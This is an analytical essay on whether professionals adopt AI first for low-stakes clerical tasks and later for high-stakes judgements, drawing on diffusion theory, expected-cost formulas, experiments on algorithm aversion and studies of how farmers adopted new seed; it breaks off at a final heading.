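# Whether AI use in the professions starts with low-stakes tasks and spreads to high-stakes ones

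## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers do both low-stakes and high-stakes work. A surgeon dictates letters as well as operating, and a lawyer renames files as well as advising clients. A common forecast is that professionals will first use artificial intelligence (AI) where a mistake does little harm, mostly on clerical work, and hand over consequential judgements later, as experience builds trust.

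If the forecast is right, the use of AI for letters and notes is an early sign that it will be used for diagnoses and legal advice, which would give regulators, insurers and professional bodies some time to prepare. That may be why versions of the forecast appear in such different sources. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, a consultancy's report on a global survey of everyday AI use, describes a shift already under way from low-risk assistance to decisions about health, finance and transport. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* warns of the same path, which it calls "delegation creep", starting with sorting emails and drifting into screening job candidates and triaging welfare cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to spread slowly wherever errors have grave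 consequences.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, build the idea into a model of the US labour market. They rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could perform them and how much damage a failure would do, then combine the two ratings into an automation index. An activity rated 4 out of 5 for risk can score at most 0.3, however capable the AI, and one rated 5 scores zero.

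These forecasts agree that low-stakes tasks come first, but on little else. EY says the shift is happening now, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to come slowly, and Gao and Huang describe a fixed ceiling that keeps the riskiest work from ever catching up. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that predictions this loose can't be shown wrong unless someone defines what counts as handing work over to AI.

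### Stakes

The stakes of a task are how bad the result is if someone does the task wrongly and nobody catches the error in time. They depend partly on the size of the harm. A wrong figure in a tax return may cost a client a fine, while a wrong drug dose may kill. They also depend on whether the error can be undone, because an error that someone can reverse next week does less damage than the same error made permanently. The chance that someone notices matters too. A reader usually spots a misspelt name in a letter, but a wrong entry in a medical record can go unnoticed for years until a prescriber relies on it.

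Detection changes how often an error does its full damage, not how severe that damage is. It still has to be considered, because a task with a terrible worst case and a dependable check downstream may be a safer place to try AI than a milder task that nobody reviews. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the three properties separately, as criticality, reversibility and verifiability. In one of its examples, drafting an email is reversible but sending it to an outsider is not, so the stakes rise when the email is sent.

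### Clerical work is not always low-stakes

The forecast usually contrasts paperwork with diagnosis. This contrast mixes the difference between low and high stakes with the difference between clerical and judgement-heavy tasks. Clerical tasks consist of recording, copying, formatting or routing information, while judgement-heavy tasks require a trained person to weigh evidence and decide. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of work.

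| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerical** | Formatting the minutes of an internal meeting | Recording a patient's drug allergy |
| **Judgement-heavy** | Brainstorming a conference talk | Deciding whether a patient with chest pain can go home |

Evidence from the top-left and bottom-right cells cannot show which difference matters. If professionals use AI for minutes and avoid it for chest pain, they may fear the consequences of a mistake, or they may find AI better at formatting than at medicine. Evidence from the other two cells can help separate these explanations. If professionals use AI for conference talks well before they use it for allergy records, that would suggest that stakes matter more, while the opposite order would suggest that the ease of reducing a task to rules does.

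Writers on AI in the professions often distinguish clerical work from judgement without separately considering the stakes. For law, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides drawn from his essay with Kapoor, separates information processing (summarising, translating, searching, redacting) from work that needs creativity or judgement, such as crafting a legal argument. Redaction is information processing, but a lawyer who misses one name can expose a client's secrets to the other side. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) finds that the tasks on which people use AI score high for decision-making (a median of 7.8) and much lower for routine (4.2). That is good evidence against the idea that AI use starts and stays with drudgery, but these scores don't show how high the stakes are, because a task can require many decisions and still do no harm when they go wrong.

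### Adoption, diffusion and delegation

Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a technology for a given task. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a group over time. Delegation means letting AI carry out a task or decision without a person approving each step. A radiologist who consults an AI reading of every scan but signs every report has adopted the software without delegating to it. Delegation occurs when a hospital lets the software issue reports on normal scans by itself.

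*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handing over a whole task from taking advice. In the study, 289 US adults responded to scenarios from nine areas of life. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than health or professional tasks, and in their written answers they often wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined cases, so they don't show what people actually do.

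Records of actual use support this. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026 and rated how far the user or the AI led the work. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 53.3% of conversations about converting document formats, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Because people do bring medical questions to Claude, a forecaster who asks about adoption could conclude from these conversations that high-stakes use has arrived, while one who asks about delegation could conclude that it has not.

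### What diffusion theory offers

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the American sociologist Everett Rogers and his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers observed that new ideas tend to spread along an S-curve. A few people adopt the innovation first, adoption speeds up as others copy them, and it levels off when few potential users remain. He grouped adopters by when they joined: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early and a late majority (34% each) and laggards (the last 16%).

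Rogers used five attributes, as potential users perceive them, to explain why some innovations spread faster than others. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits existing habits and values. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how far someone can try it on a small scale before committing. Observability is how easily others can see the results.

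Trialability bears on stakes most directly. A lawyer can let AI draft ten internal memos and throw away the bad ones, much as a farmer can sow a test plot before the whole farm, but the lawyer can't throw away advice that a client has already acted on. Observability affects how people learn whether the AI is any good. When the result of a decision takes years to show, neither the user nor the user's colleagues find out. Both attributes favour low-stakes tasks. Relative advantage can favour high-stakes ones, since a better answer is worth more where more depends on it. Rogers's theory therefore neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts the forecast.

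The adopter groups and the S-curve mostly describe who adopts an innovation first, while the forecast about AI concerns which task comes first. Treating "AI for drafting letters" and "AI for diagnosis" as separate innovations, each with its own curve and attributes, only partly solves this problem. Both uses may come through the same chatbot subscription, in which case someone who has paid for one has already paid for the other.

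### Four tests

The forecast contains four predictions, and each can hold while the others fail.

The level test is whether, at a single date, people use AI more on low-stakes tasks than on high-stakes ones. It requires a rate, either the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it or the share of occasions on which they do. Chat records alone don't provide this rate, because they don't show how much of people's work is high-stakes. If, for example, 12% of chats concern high-stakes work, people use AI for such work unusually often if it makes up 5% of everything they do, but unusually rarely if it makes up 30%. Shao and colleagues' finding that 56% of the conversations with an assessable task fell in their two upper tiers of importance therefore doesn't by itself refute the forecast. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, use a measure closer to what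 the test requires, the share of workers in each task who have adopted AI. They warn that conversations in chat logs tend to be classified under generic activities common to many occupations. They also find that exposure scores, which predict how much AI could help with a task, explain only part of the variation in actual use.

The claim could plausibly fail the level test. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a study of software developers, those keenest on new technology used AI more on tasks for which they felt highly accountable, using it to check their work. Developers less drawn to technology showed no such pattern.

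Whether low-stakes use began earlier is a historical question, and the answer depends on what counts as beginning. The first experimental program, the first commercial product and the year when a tenth of a profession uses the technology can be decades apart, so the test has to use the same threshold for low-stakes and high-stakes tasks.

The spread test follows the same people or organisations over time to see whether those that started with low-stakes uses went on to high-stakes ones. Two surveys of different samples cannot show this, because high-stakes use might rise when specialists who never used AI for their letters buy a diagnostic tool. Even when the same people do move from low-stakes to high-stakes uses, the cause could be a better model that improved results on every task at once. In a stronger version of the forecast, the early use causes the later one. Economists call this effect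 spillover, meaning that using AI on one task makes the same person more likely to use it on another.

Last comes the closing gap: high-stakes use should catch up. Here the S-curve sets a trap. A standard formula for it is

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-m)}}$$

where *A* is the share of people using AI for a task in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed and *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Take two tasks that both end at 100% and both need four years to climb from 10% to 90%, with the high-stakes task running two years behind. The numbers are invented, but the shape is general.

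| Year | Low-stakes use | High-stakes use | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 21 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 4 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 9 |

A researcher who surveyed in years 1 and 3 would see the gap more than double and might conclude that high-stakes use was not following, even though it was exactly on course. A researcher could just as easily mistake a ceiling for a delay. If the high-stakes task had a ceiling of 50%, as a fixed limit like Gao and Huang's would imply, the early data would look much the same, but the gap would never close.

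### How to rate the stakes of a task

All of these tests depend on deciding which tasks are high-stakes, and the available ratings all have faults. The best-known comes from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake they could not easily correct, on a five-point scale from "not serious at all" to "extremely serious". Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context* has a nearly identical definition. The wording fits the idea of stakes well because it assumes the mistake has taken effect.

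According to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), O*NET describes occupations, not individual jobs, and it has one rating on this item for each of 894 occupations. In Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a compilation of the data, family doctors have the highest score, 4.97 out of 5, and short-term substitute teachers the lowest, 1.33. The 4.97 covers both a referral letter and a cancer diagnosis, so the ratings can't separate low-stakes tasks from high-stakes ones within an occupation. Asking people about their own work also produces oddities in the ranking. Family doctors score above anaesthesiologists (4.53), and motorcycle mechanics tie with nuclear reactor operators (4.61).

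Scoring the stakes of a whole occupation can make the forecast look more wrong than it is, because lower-stakes tasks get counted as high-stakes when a doctor, for instance, is involved. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which sorted software tools for AI agents with the help of O*NET, found that in high-stakes occupations the tools mostly serve lower-stakes parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

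Other researchers rate smaller units, usually by asking a language model. Shao and colleagues had a model judge each conversation on irreversibility, impact, and whether the work stayed private or reached outsiders, then place it in one of four tiers. Rating conversations gets much closer to the task, but these ratings were only lightly checked. For each measure, the researchers labelled ten conversations by hand and rewrote the instructions until the model agreed with them on all ten, which is little evidence that it would agree on others. Gao and Huang checked their models more thoroughly, against 31 human experts who ranked a sample of 100 activities. The experts' rankings were close to the models' on technical feasibility (a correlation of 0.88) but much less so on risk (0.53 for managers and 0.57 for technologists).

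Regulators have their own risk ratings. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest review for class III, and the EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of an outright ban, on listed "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Unlike researchers' scores, these classes have legal force. But they follow a product's declared purpose, so a doctor who types a difficult case into a general chatbot may be doing high-stakes work with software that has no device class. The classes also affect how quickly AI is adopted, because a higher class brings a longer approval process. If class III devices spread slowly, we can't tell from the class alone whether doctors feared harm or were waiting for approval.

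## How the cost of errors decides whether AI is used for a task

The simplest reason to expect professionals to use AI for low-stakes tasks first is that mistakes in those tasks do little harm. A professional who gives a task to AI saves some time and takes on some extra risk, and the choice depends on whether the time saved outweighs the risk. Writing this comparison as a formula shows when high stakes are a reason to keep AI out of a task and when they are a reason to use it.

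### The choice for one task

Suppose AI saves a professional *s* minutes on a task, checking its output takes *c* minutes, and a minute of the professional's time is worth *w*. The benefit is *w*(*s* − *c*). Against this stands a chance *p* that the AI adds an error the professional would not have made alone. The professional catches a share *d* of those errors, and each one that gets through causes a loss *L*, which is the stakes of the task expressed in money. AI is worth using if

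$$w(s - c) > p(1 - d)L$$

The following two cases are invented, and their numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. In the first, a doctor lets AI write up a routine visit. In the second, the same doctor lets AI choose the dose of a dangerous drug.

| | Visit note | Dosing decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a minute (*w*) | \$2 | \$2 |
| Minutes saved (*s*) | 5 | 3 |
| Minutes spent checking (*c*) | 1 | 2 |
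| Chance of an added error (*p*) | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 90% | 80% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (*L*) | \$100 | \$50,000 |
| **Value of time saved** | **\$8** | **\$2** |
| **Expected loss** | **\$0.50** | **\$100** |

The doctor should use the AI only for notes, even though it makes far fewer mistakes on doses. A dosing error gets past the doctor once in every 500 uses, and that rate would have to fall fiftyfold, to one in 25,000, for the AI to be worth using for doses. Even if the AI were that good, the doctor would have trouble confirming it. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* cases without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so establishing a rate of one in 25,000 would take about 75,000 cases without an error.

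As AI improves, tasks with a small *L* should therefore become worthwhile first, which matches the usual forecast. But the formula doesn't distinguish clerical tasks from judgement-heavy ones. If the visit note also records a drug allergy, and an uncaught error costs \$10,000 instead of \$100, the expected loss is \$50. The time saved is still worth only \$8, so the doctor should type the note instead of using AI.

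The formula also supposes that the AI adds errors on balance. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In their model a person either accepts an AI recommendation unchecked or solves the problem personally, at a cost in effort λ. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. If the person is right with probability *a*, accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least

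$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1 + \beta}$$

If the penalty for an error is 1, a person who is right 95% of the time and whose effort costs 0.5 should accept any recommendation in which the AI is at least 70% confident. The threshold rises to 90% with a penalty of 9 and to 94.5% with a penalty of 99, but it never passes 95%, however large the penalty. A rational user with a lot at stake therefore requires the AI to be as accurate as they are, but no more accurate. If the AI is more accurate than the professional, higher stakes become a reason to use it. These thresholds assume that the AI's stated confidence is correct and that people know their own accuracy, both of which are hard to achieve in practice.

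### Checking as a cost of its own

So far *c* and *d* have been fixed numbers, but professionals choose how long to check, and longer checks catch more. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this with diminishing returns, so that each further bit of effort finds fewer of the remaining errors. One of their formulas, put in minutes, is *d* = 1 − *e*<sup>−α*c*</sup>, where α measures how good the person is at finding the AI's mistakes. Putting it into the inequality above gives the checking time that minimises the total cost:

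$$c^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha p L}{w}$$

In the dosing case, catching 80% of errors in two minutes implies an α of about 0.8, and the best checking time is 6.6 minutes, more than twice the time the AI saves. Even with a check of that length, the doctor loses about \$10 a case by using AI, compared with \$98 with a two-minute check.

Because the best checking time grows with the logarithm of *L*, a tenfold rise in *L* adds just under three minutes to it. So high stakes alone don't make AI not worth using. It isn't worth using for the dose because choosing a dose takes the doctor almost as little time as checking one. If the AI saved 30 minutes instead of three, say on a long treatment plan with the same error rate and the same loss, using it would gain the doctor about \$44 a case. On this reasoning, among high-stakes tasks, AI should arrive early in those that take a long time to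 do and little time to check.

But some errors may be invisible however long someone looks. If 5% of the AI's dosing errors look sensible on the page, they cost an expected \$25 a case that no amount of checking removes. Fluent writing makes this worse. According to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people who rated medical advice without knowing its source found the AI's answers more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. Doctors presumably catch more errors than these lay readers, but a plausible wrong answer is harder for anyone to spot than a misspelt name.

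In Huang and colleagues' model, the gain from delegating grows in proportion to how often a worker delegates, so the best policy for a given kind of task is to always or never delegate it. A slight improvement in the AI, or in the worker's skill at checking, can therefore lead them to switch from doing the task by hand to using AI every time. The model also has a third regime, in which the worker delegates without checking.

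They also conclude that the worker weighs a personal *L*, which can differ a lot from the institution's loss. In the dosing case, suppose an error costs the hospital \$50,000 but costs the doctor only \$500, an amount that depends partly on liability rules. The doctor's best choice is then to use the AI, check for less than a minute and catch about half of its errors. The doctor comes out ahead by \$1.78 a case, while the hospital's expected loss is about \$248. This happens even though nobody is careless or mistaken about the AI. High stakes for an institution therefore will not stop its staff from using AI unless the stakes are high for the staff too.

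*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument for the whole economy. It argues that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the work stays high because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. It says chatbots and image generators found customers early because anyone can look at a picture and see whether it is right. As tasks get longer and more complex, the paper predicts that commercial pressure will lead people to use unchecked output and that hidden risks will build up. That would bring AI into high-stakes work sooner than the formula recommends.

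### When AI adds a check

In the cases above, AI takes over part of the professional's judgement and the professional checks it. The roles can also be reversed, as when a doctor decides on the dose as before and the AI then checks it for mistakes. This saves no time, so the first half of the formula drops out. The benefit is the chance of catching an error that would otherwise have reached the patient.

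Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the doctor gets 0.5% of doses wrong and the AI catches 20% of those mistakes. It then prevents one error in every thousand cases, which is worth \$50 a case if each error costs \$50,000. Although this AI misses four out of five mistakes, it is still worth having because it can only add to the doctor's judgement, not replace it.

If the doctor needs a minute to read each result, and one case in ten brings a false alarm that takes five minutes to resolve, the check itself costs an average of \$3 a case. The table compares this use with the AI that picks the dose, changing only the loss.

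| Loss from an error | Net value when AI picks the dose | Net value when AI checks the dose |
|---|---|---|
| \$100 | +\$1.80 | −\$2.90 |
| \$1,000 | \$0 | −\$2 |
| \$10,000 | −\$18 | +\$7 |
| \$50,000 | −\$98 | +\$47 |

When errors are serious, professionals are less likely to let AI replace their judgement and more likely to use it as an extra check. A second opinion isn't worth paying for on the minutes of a meeting, but it can be on a cancer scan, which is why some mammography programmes have long had a second reader. The keen developers in *AI Where It Matters* fit this pattern, since they used AI to check the work they felt accountable for.

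The gain depends on the professional staying as careful as before. If the doctor relaxes because the software is checking their work, and the error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.625%, the errors the AI catches only make up for the extra mistakes. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before forming a view has also let it replace some of their own judgement, however the software is labelled.

This complicates the level test, which compares AI use on low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. A survey that asks doctors whether they use AI for diagnosis counts those who ask a chatbot for the answer together with those who ask it what they might have overlooked. The formula predicts that the first practice should become rarer as stakes rise and the second more common, so the combined figure for diagnosis could be higher or lower than the figure for a low-stakes task.

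### Do people rely on AI less when more is at stake?

The formula describes how a person would choose by calculating carefully. Several experiments have tested whether people choose this way, and some find that people avoid AI in serious cases even when, by the formula, they should use it.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students played a businessperson choosing between an algorithm and a human expert to carry out a service. Each student saw one of six services. Three had possibly grave consequences (driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three had trivial ones (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). For every service, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human 60%, and students earned €4 for a success. The researchers decided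 the outcome by drawing from a pack of cards, so students had no reason to doubt the odds.

The algorithm was more likely to succeed in all six services, but while 70.8% of students chose it in the trivial cases, only 50.7% did in the serious ones. Economists call the refusal to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion", and here it was most common where an error would do the most harm. The six services differ in more than their stakes, though, so people may think about criminal files and recipes differently for other reasons. The students also rated even the recipe choice as fairly serious, at 7.9 out of 10.

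*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a single business decision and changing only its consequences. Half of 150 students read that failure would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that it could end the company. The share who preferred the human consultant, who again had the worse record, was 17.3% in the first group and 30.7% in the second. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), though it was larger and clearer among the 99 business students, at 11.5% against 36.2%. Even when the company's survival was in question, about 69% of all students in that group chose the computer program.

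*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, November 2026) suggests otherwise. In the experiment, 600 Americans acted as managers and assigned projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, they saw the relative accuracy of the two and how much the worker would enjoy the job compared with their usual work. Each participant made 63 choices, split equally between projects labelled low, medium and high stakes.

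The researchers then calculated that offsetting one point of accuracy took 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, a low-stakes project would still tend to go to a person who would enjoy it about 30 points more, but at high stakes the person would have to enjoy it about 61 points more. Higher stakes pushed people towards the more accurate worker, including when that was the AI.

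All 21 language models given the same choices also put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose, and most did so much more sharply than people did. This may matter if managers start asking chatbots how to divide up the work.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Collins and colleagues measured how much weight people put on accuracy, which can rise even while people keep some general preference for a human. Their participants also saw the accuracy gap on a slider 63 times, which made it hard to ignore, whereas Filiz's students made one choice inside a story. In real work, people seldom see so clearly how accurate an AI is on a given task. Neither experiment used real managers, and in Collins's, "high stakes" was only a label.

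### Stakes or the kind of task?

The apparent effect of stakes may also reflect how objective a task seems. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, mainly about perceived objectivity. People relied on algorithms less for consequential tasks. In a test with real advertisements, they clicked about equally often on ads for financial advice from an algorithm and from a human, but much less often on ads for dating advice when it came from an algorithm. Bad financial advice can surely do more damage than bad dating advice, yet people avoided the algorithm mainly for dating, the more subjective task.

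Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the same research, reports that more people clicked on the algorithm's dating advice when the advertisement presented dating as a matter for quantitative data. But Filiz and colleagues regrouped their six services by how much human skill each seemed to need and found no difference between the groups. There is decent evidence that subjectivity is a separate barrier, but it doesn't replace the evidence on stakes.

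The distinction between replacing judgement and adding a check also appears in medicine. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found across a series of studies that people were less willing to use care from an AI than from a human of equal ability, partly because they worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. The reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human clinician's decision.

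In three of the studies, people compared a human with an AI for skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and a pacemaker operation. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined the results in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and pointed out that people on average preferred the AI whenever it had the better record. Average ratings in these cases ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI.

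Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. In another of their studies, people chose among providers with different accuracy and prices. Being an AI counted against a provider slightly more than accuracy counted in its favour, and price mattered much less. On either reading, patients will accept AI despite disliking it if its results are sufficiently better. That fits the formula, with the dislike added on the same side as *L*.

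Patients may object to AI even in a supporting role. In a randomised survey, Chen and Cui (2025) found that patients trusted doctors who explicitly avoided AI in diagnosis more than doctors who used it moderately or extensively. A doctor might therefore lose patients by using AI even as a careful second check. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports on a study in which people found human nurses more credible than AI, although the content of the advice often mattered more than who gave it.

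### Once the advice is on the screen

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied both whether people choose to consult an AI and what they do with its answer. They asked people six hard questions about details in films and deliberately supplied wrong AI advice. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

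People asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44. In another experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before each question, the number fell from 5.27 to 4.53. These are reductions of 9% and 14% from a very high level. Accuracy improved, from 10% of answers to 17% in the first experiment, but people with the same money at stake and no AI got 33% right. When the software showed its advice without being asked, participants still hardly ever declined to answer. The stakes were tiny, so a larger sum might have had a larger effect.

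In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of computer-generated creatures. An AI gave a recommendation for each of the 40 cases and was wrong in 12. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, which participants would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 90%.

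The high-stakes group spent longer on each case with AI support but also accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. Johnson suggests that people who could not be sure of their own reading deferred to the AI under pressure. The result is tentative because there were so few participants, and they were not doctors. If it holds up, *L* and *d* are not independent. The formula assumes that more care raises the share of errors caught, but in this experiment the group that spent more time and was more anxious caught fewer.

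### What the older studies can still show

Several of these studies predate the AI that professionals now use. Castelo's and Longoni's work appeared in 2019, and Filiz and colleagues ran their six-service experiment in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The level of reluctance they measured is a poor guide to how reluctant people are in 2026. The distinction between objective and subjective tasks is probably outdated too. Castelo and colleagues found that it disappeared when participants read about algorithms that make art and recognise emotions, and most people have now seen AI write a passable poem.

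The effect of stakes is more likely to have lasted. The students in Filiz's experiment knew the exact odds, so their choices did not depend on how good the software of 2020 was. The effect went in the same direction in the retest, which took place in spring 2024, when chatbots were already common. Overall, 24% chose the weaker human expert in the retest, compared with 39% in the earlier experiment, but the tasks and the students were different, so the drop may not reflect growing familiarity with AI.

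These participants were mostly students, consumers and online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, and they were often told in advance how accurate the AI was. None of them had to answer to a patient or client afterwards. A doctor or lawyer does the same kind of task hundreds of times, forms an impression of *p* from the cases that went well or badly, and may apply that impression to other work.

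## How use on one task leads to use on others

The usual forecast depends on professionals applying what they learn about AI in one kind of work to another. Researchers developed much of the theory of such learning by studying farmers, who also have to decide how far to trust something new after a small trial.

### Farmers and their test plots

For *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities*, Ryan and Gross (1943) interviewed farmers about how they came to plant hybrid corn, a new seed that withstood drought and disease better than the old kind. Farmers typically sowed it on a small part of their land first and planted more after seeing the harvest. They usually heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours did more to persuade them.

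A small trial made sense because the seed cost a lot. Hybrid corn could not reproduce, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) explains, so farmers could not save seed from the last harvest, and money was short in the Depression. Adoption was slow even though farmers could try the seed first. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* reports an average of seven years between hearing of hybrid corn and adopting it, and Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, found that some farmers used it a decade before others.

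A test plot of hybrid corn is good evidence about the rest of the farm because the soil is much the same, the weather is identical and the crop is still corn. In the same way, a lawyer who tries AI on ten internal memos learns how well it handles internal memos. The hybrid corn example doesn't show whether the lawyer also learns how well AI would handle advice to clients.

The closest parallel to the forecast about AI in the farming studies is probably *Farmers' Stepwise Adoption of Technological Packages* (Byerlee and Hesse de Polanco, 1986), a study of barley farmers in a high valley in Mexico. Agricultural programmes conventionally promoted innovations such as improved varieties, fertiliser and herbicide as a package, but the farmers adopted them one at a time, even though how well each worked depended on which others were in use. According to the paper, the steps reflected how profitable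 and how risky each component was in each of the valley's two rainfall zones. Because profit counted as well as risk, a risky component that paid well could come early.

Leathers and Smale (1991), in *A Bayesian Approach to Explaining Sequential Adoption of Components*, gave another reason for adopting in steps. In their model, a farmer may adopt one part of a package to learn about the whole, so the first part is worth more than the harvest it adds.

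*Sequential Adoption of Package Technologies* (Aldana, Foltz and colleagues, 2010) looked for this kind of learning among 738 corn farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The farmers could buy genetically modified seed with a single trait, such as tolerance of a weedkiller, or "stacked" seed that combined several. Of those who first planted modified corn in 2000 or 2001, 53.4% planned to use stacked seed in 2006, compared with 29.6% of those who started in 2004 or 2005.

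Early starters may have been more interested in new seed. The researchers therefore controlled for the year each farmer began, and still found that farmers became more likely to plant stacked seed as they gained experience. This helps, but the effects of experience, starting year and current year are hard to separate because experience is the current year minus the starting year. They also found that a farmer's own experience mattered less later on, when farmers could draw on more common knowledge, and that farmers with a college education needed fewer trials.

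### What a run of good results proves

The models in these studies are Bayesian, which means that the user starts with a belief and revises it after each result. Suppose a lawyer who has never used AI for a task expects it to go wrong about one time in ten, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen ten cases and one error. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1, 9), where 1 stands for errors and 9 for successes. Each new case adds one to the matching number, so after *n* cases with *k* errors she expects an error rate of

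$$\frac{1 + k}{10 + n}$$

After 100 cases without an error, her estimate has dropped from 10% to 1/110, or about 0.9%. Most of the drop came in the first ten cases, which halved it to 5%. Her starting estimate hardly matters by now, since a colleague who started at 50%, based on only two imagined cases, would be at about 1%. A single error among the 100 cases would double the lawyer's estimate to 1.8%.

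For a low-stakes task, the best guess of 0.9% may be all she needs. Where an error can ruin someone, she will also want to know how high the true rate could be. If the AI errs with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the rule of thumb behind the dosing example in the previous section. After 100 clean cases, the true rate could still plausibly be 3%.

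Halving the acceptable error rate therefore doubles the number of clean cases needed. The last column is based on 20 cases a day, five days a week, with no holidays.

| Highest tolerable error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | nearly 6 years |

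One person can collect enough cases for the top row in a week of ordinary work. The bottom row would take six years, too long for anyone to do alone, and the supplier will probably replace the model several times in that period, which makes the earlier cases weaker evidence about the current model. A single error also raises the number of cases needed from 30,000 to about 47,000.

It is hard to tell a good AI from an excellent one in a short trial. An AI that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 cases has a 94% chance of handling 60 cases without one, but an AI that makes a mistake in one of every 100 still has a 55% chance. After three days of use, either could easily look perfect to the lawyer.

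This arithmetic is the best support so far for the forecast, because it implies that users can come to trust AI quickly where errors do little harm, but only slowly where they do serious harm. But high-stakes tasks don't always require an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Bansal and colleagues' formula implied that a rational user compares the AI with the person who would otherwise do the work. If a doctor gets one diagnosis in 20 wrong, about 60 cases could be enough to show that an AI that almost never errs is better. An AI that errs 4% of the time would also be better than the doctor, but it would take about 2,700 cases to have an 80% chance of showing it.

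Professionals can also pool their results. A hundred doctors who each see 20 patients a day could collect 30,000 cases in three weeks. But somebody would have to check every case and count the errors, which is more like a clinical study than the way a doctor comes to trust a tool.

### Errors that the user never sees

The counts above depend on the user finding out whether each case was free of errors. This is fairly easy with a visit note, because the doctor remembers what the patient said. But a wrong diagnosis may be discovered months later, at another hospital, or never.

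If a user notices only a share *d* of the AI's errors, the user can conclude from *n* cases that look clean only that the true error rate is below about 3/(*dn*), not 3/*n*. A doctor who notices one error in five therefore needs about 300 clean-looking cases to support the same bound as 60 would if the doctor noticed every error. Most people don't make this correction. If the AI errs in 2.5% of cases, this doctor has a 61% chance of noticing no errors in 100 cases. A doctor who started with a Beta(1, 9) belief about the error rate and didn't make the correction would then estimate it at 0.9%, well under half the true rate.

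Poor feedback can lead people to trust AI sooner than good feedback would, because when errors are hard to see, trials seem to go well even if the AI is unreliable. This works against the model's forecast that people will be slow to trust AI with high-stakes work because they need so many trials first. How often poor feedback speeds up trust depends on how aware professionals are of their own ignorance, which the formula leaves out.

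### Do good notes predict good diagnoses?

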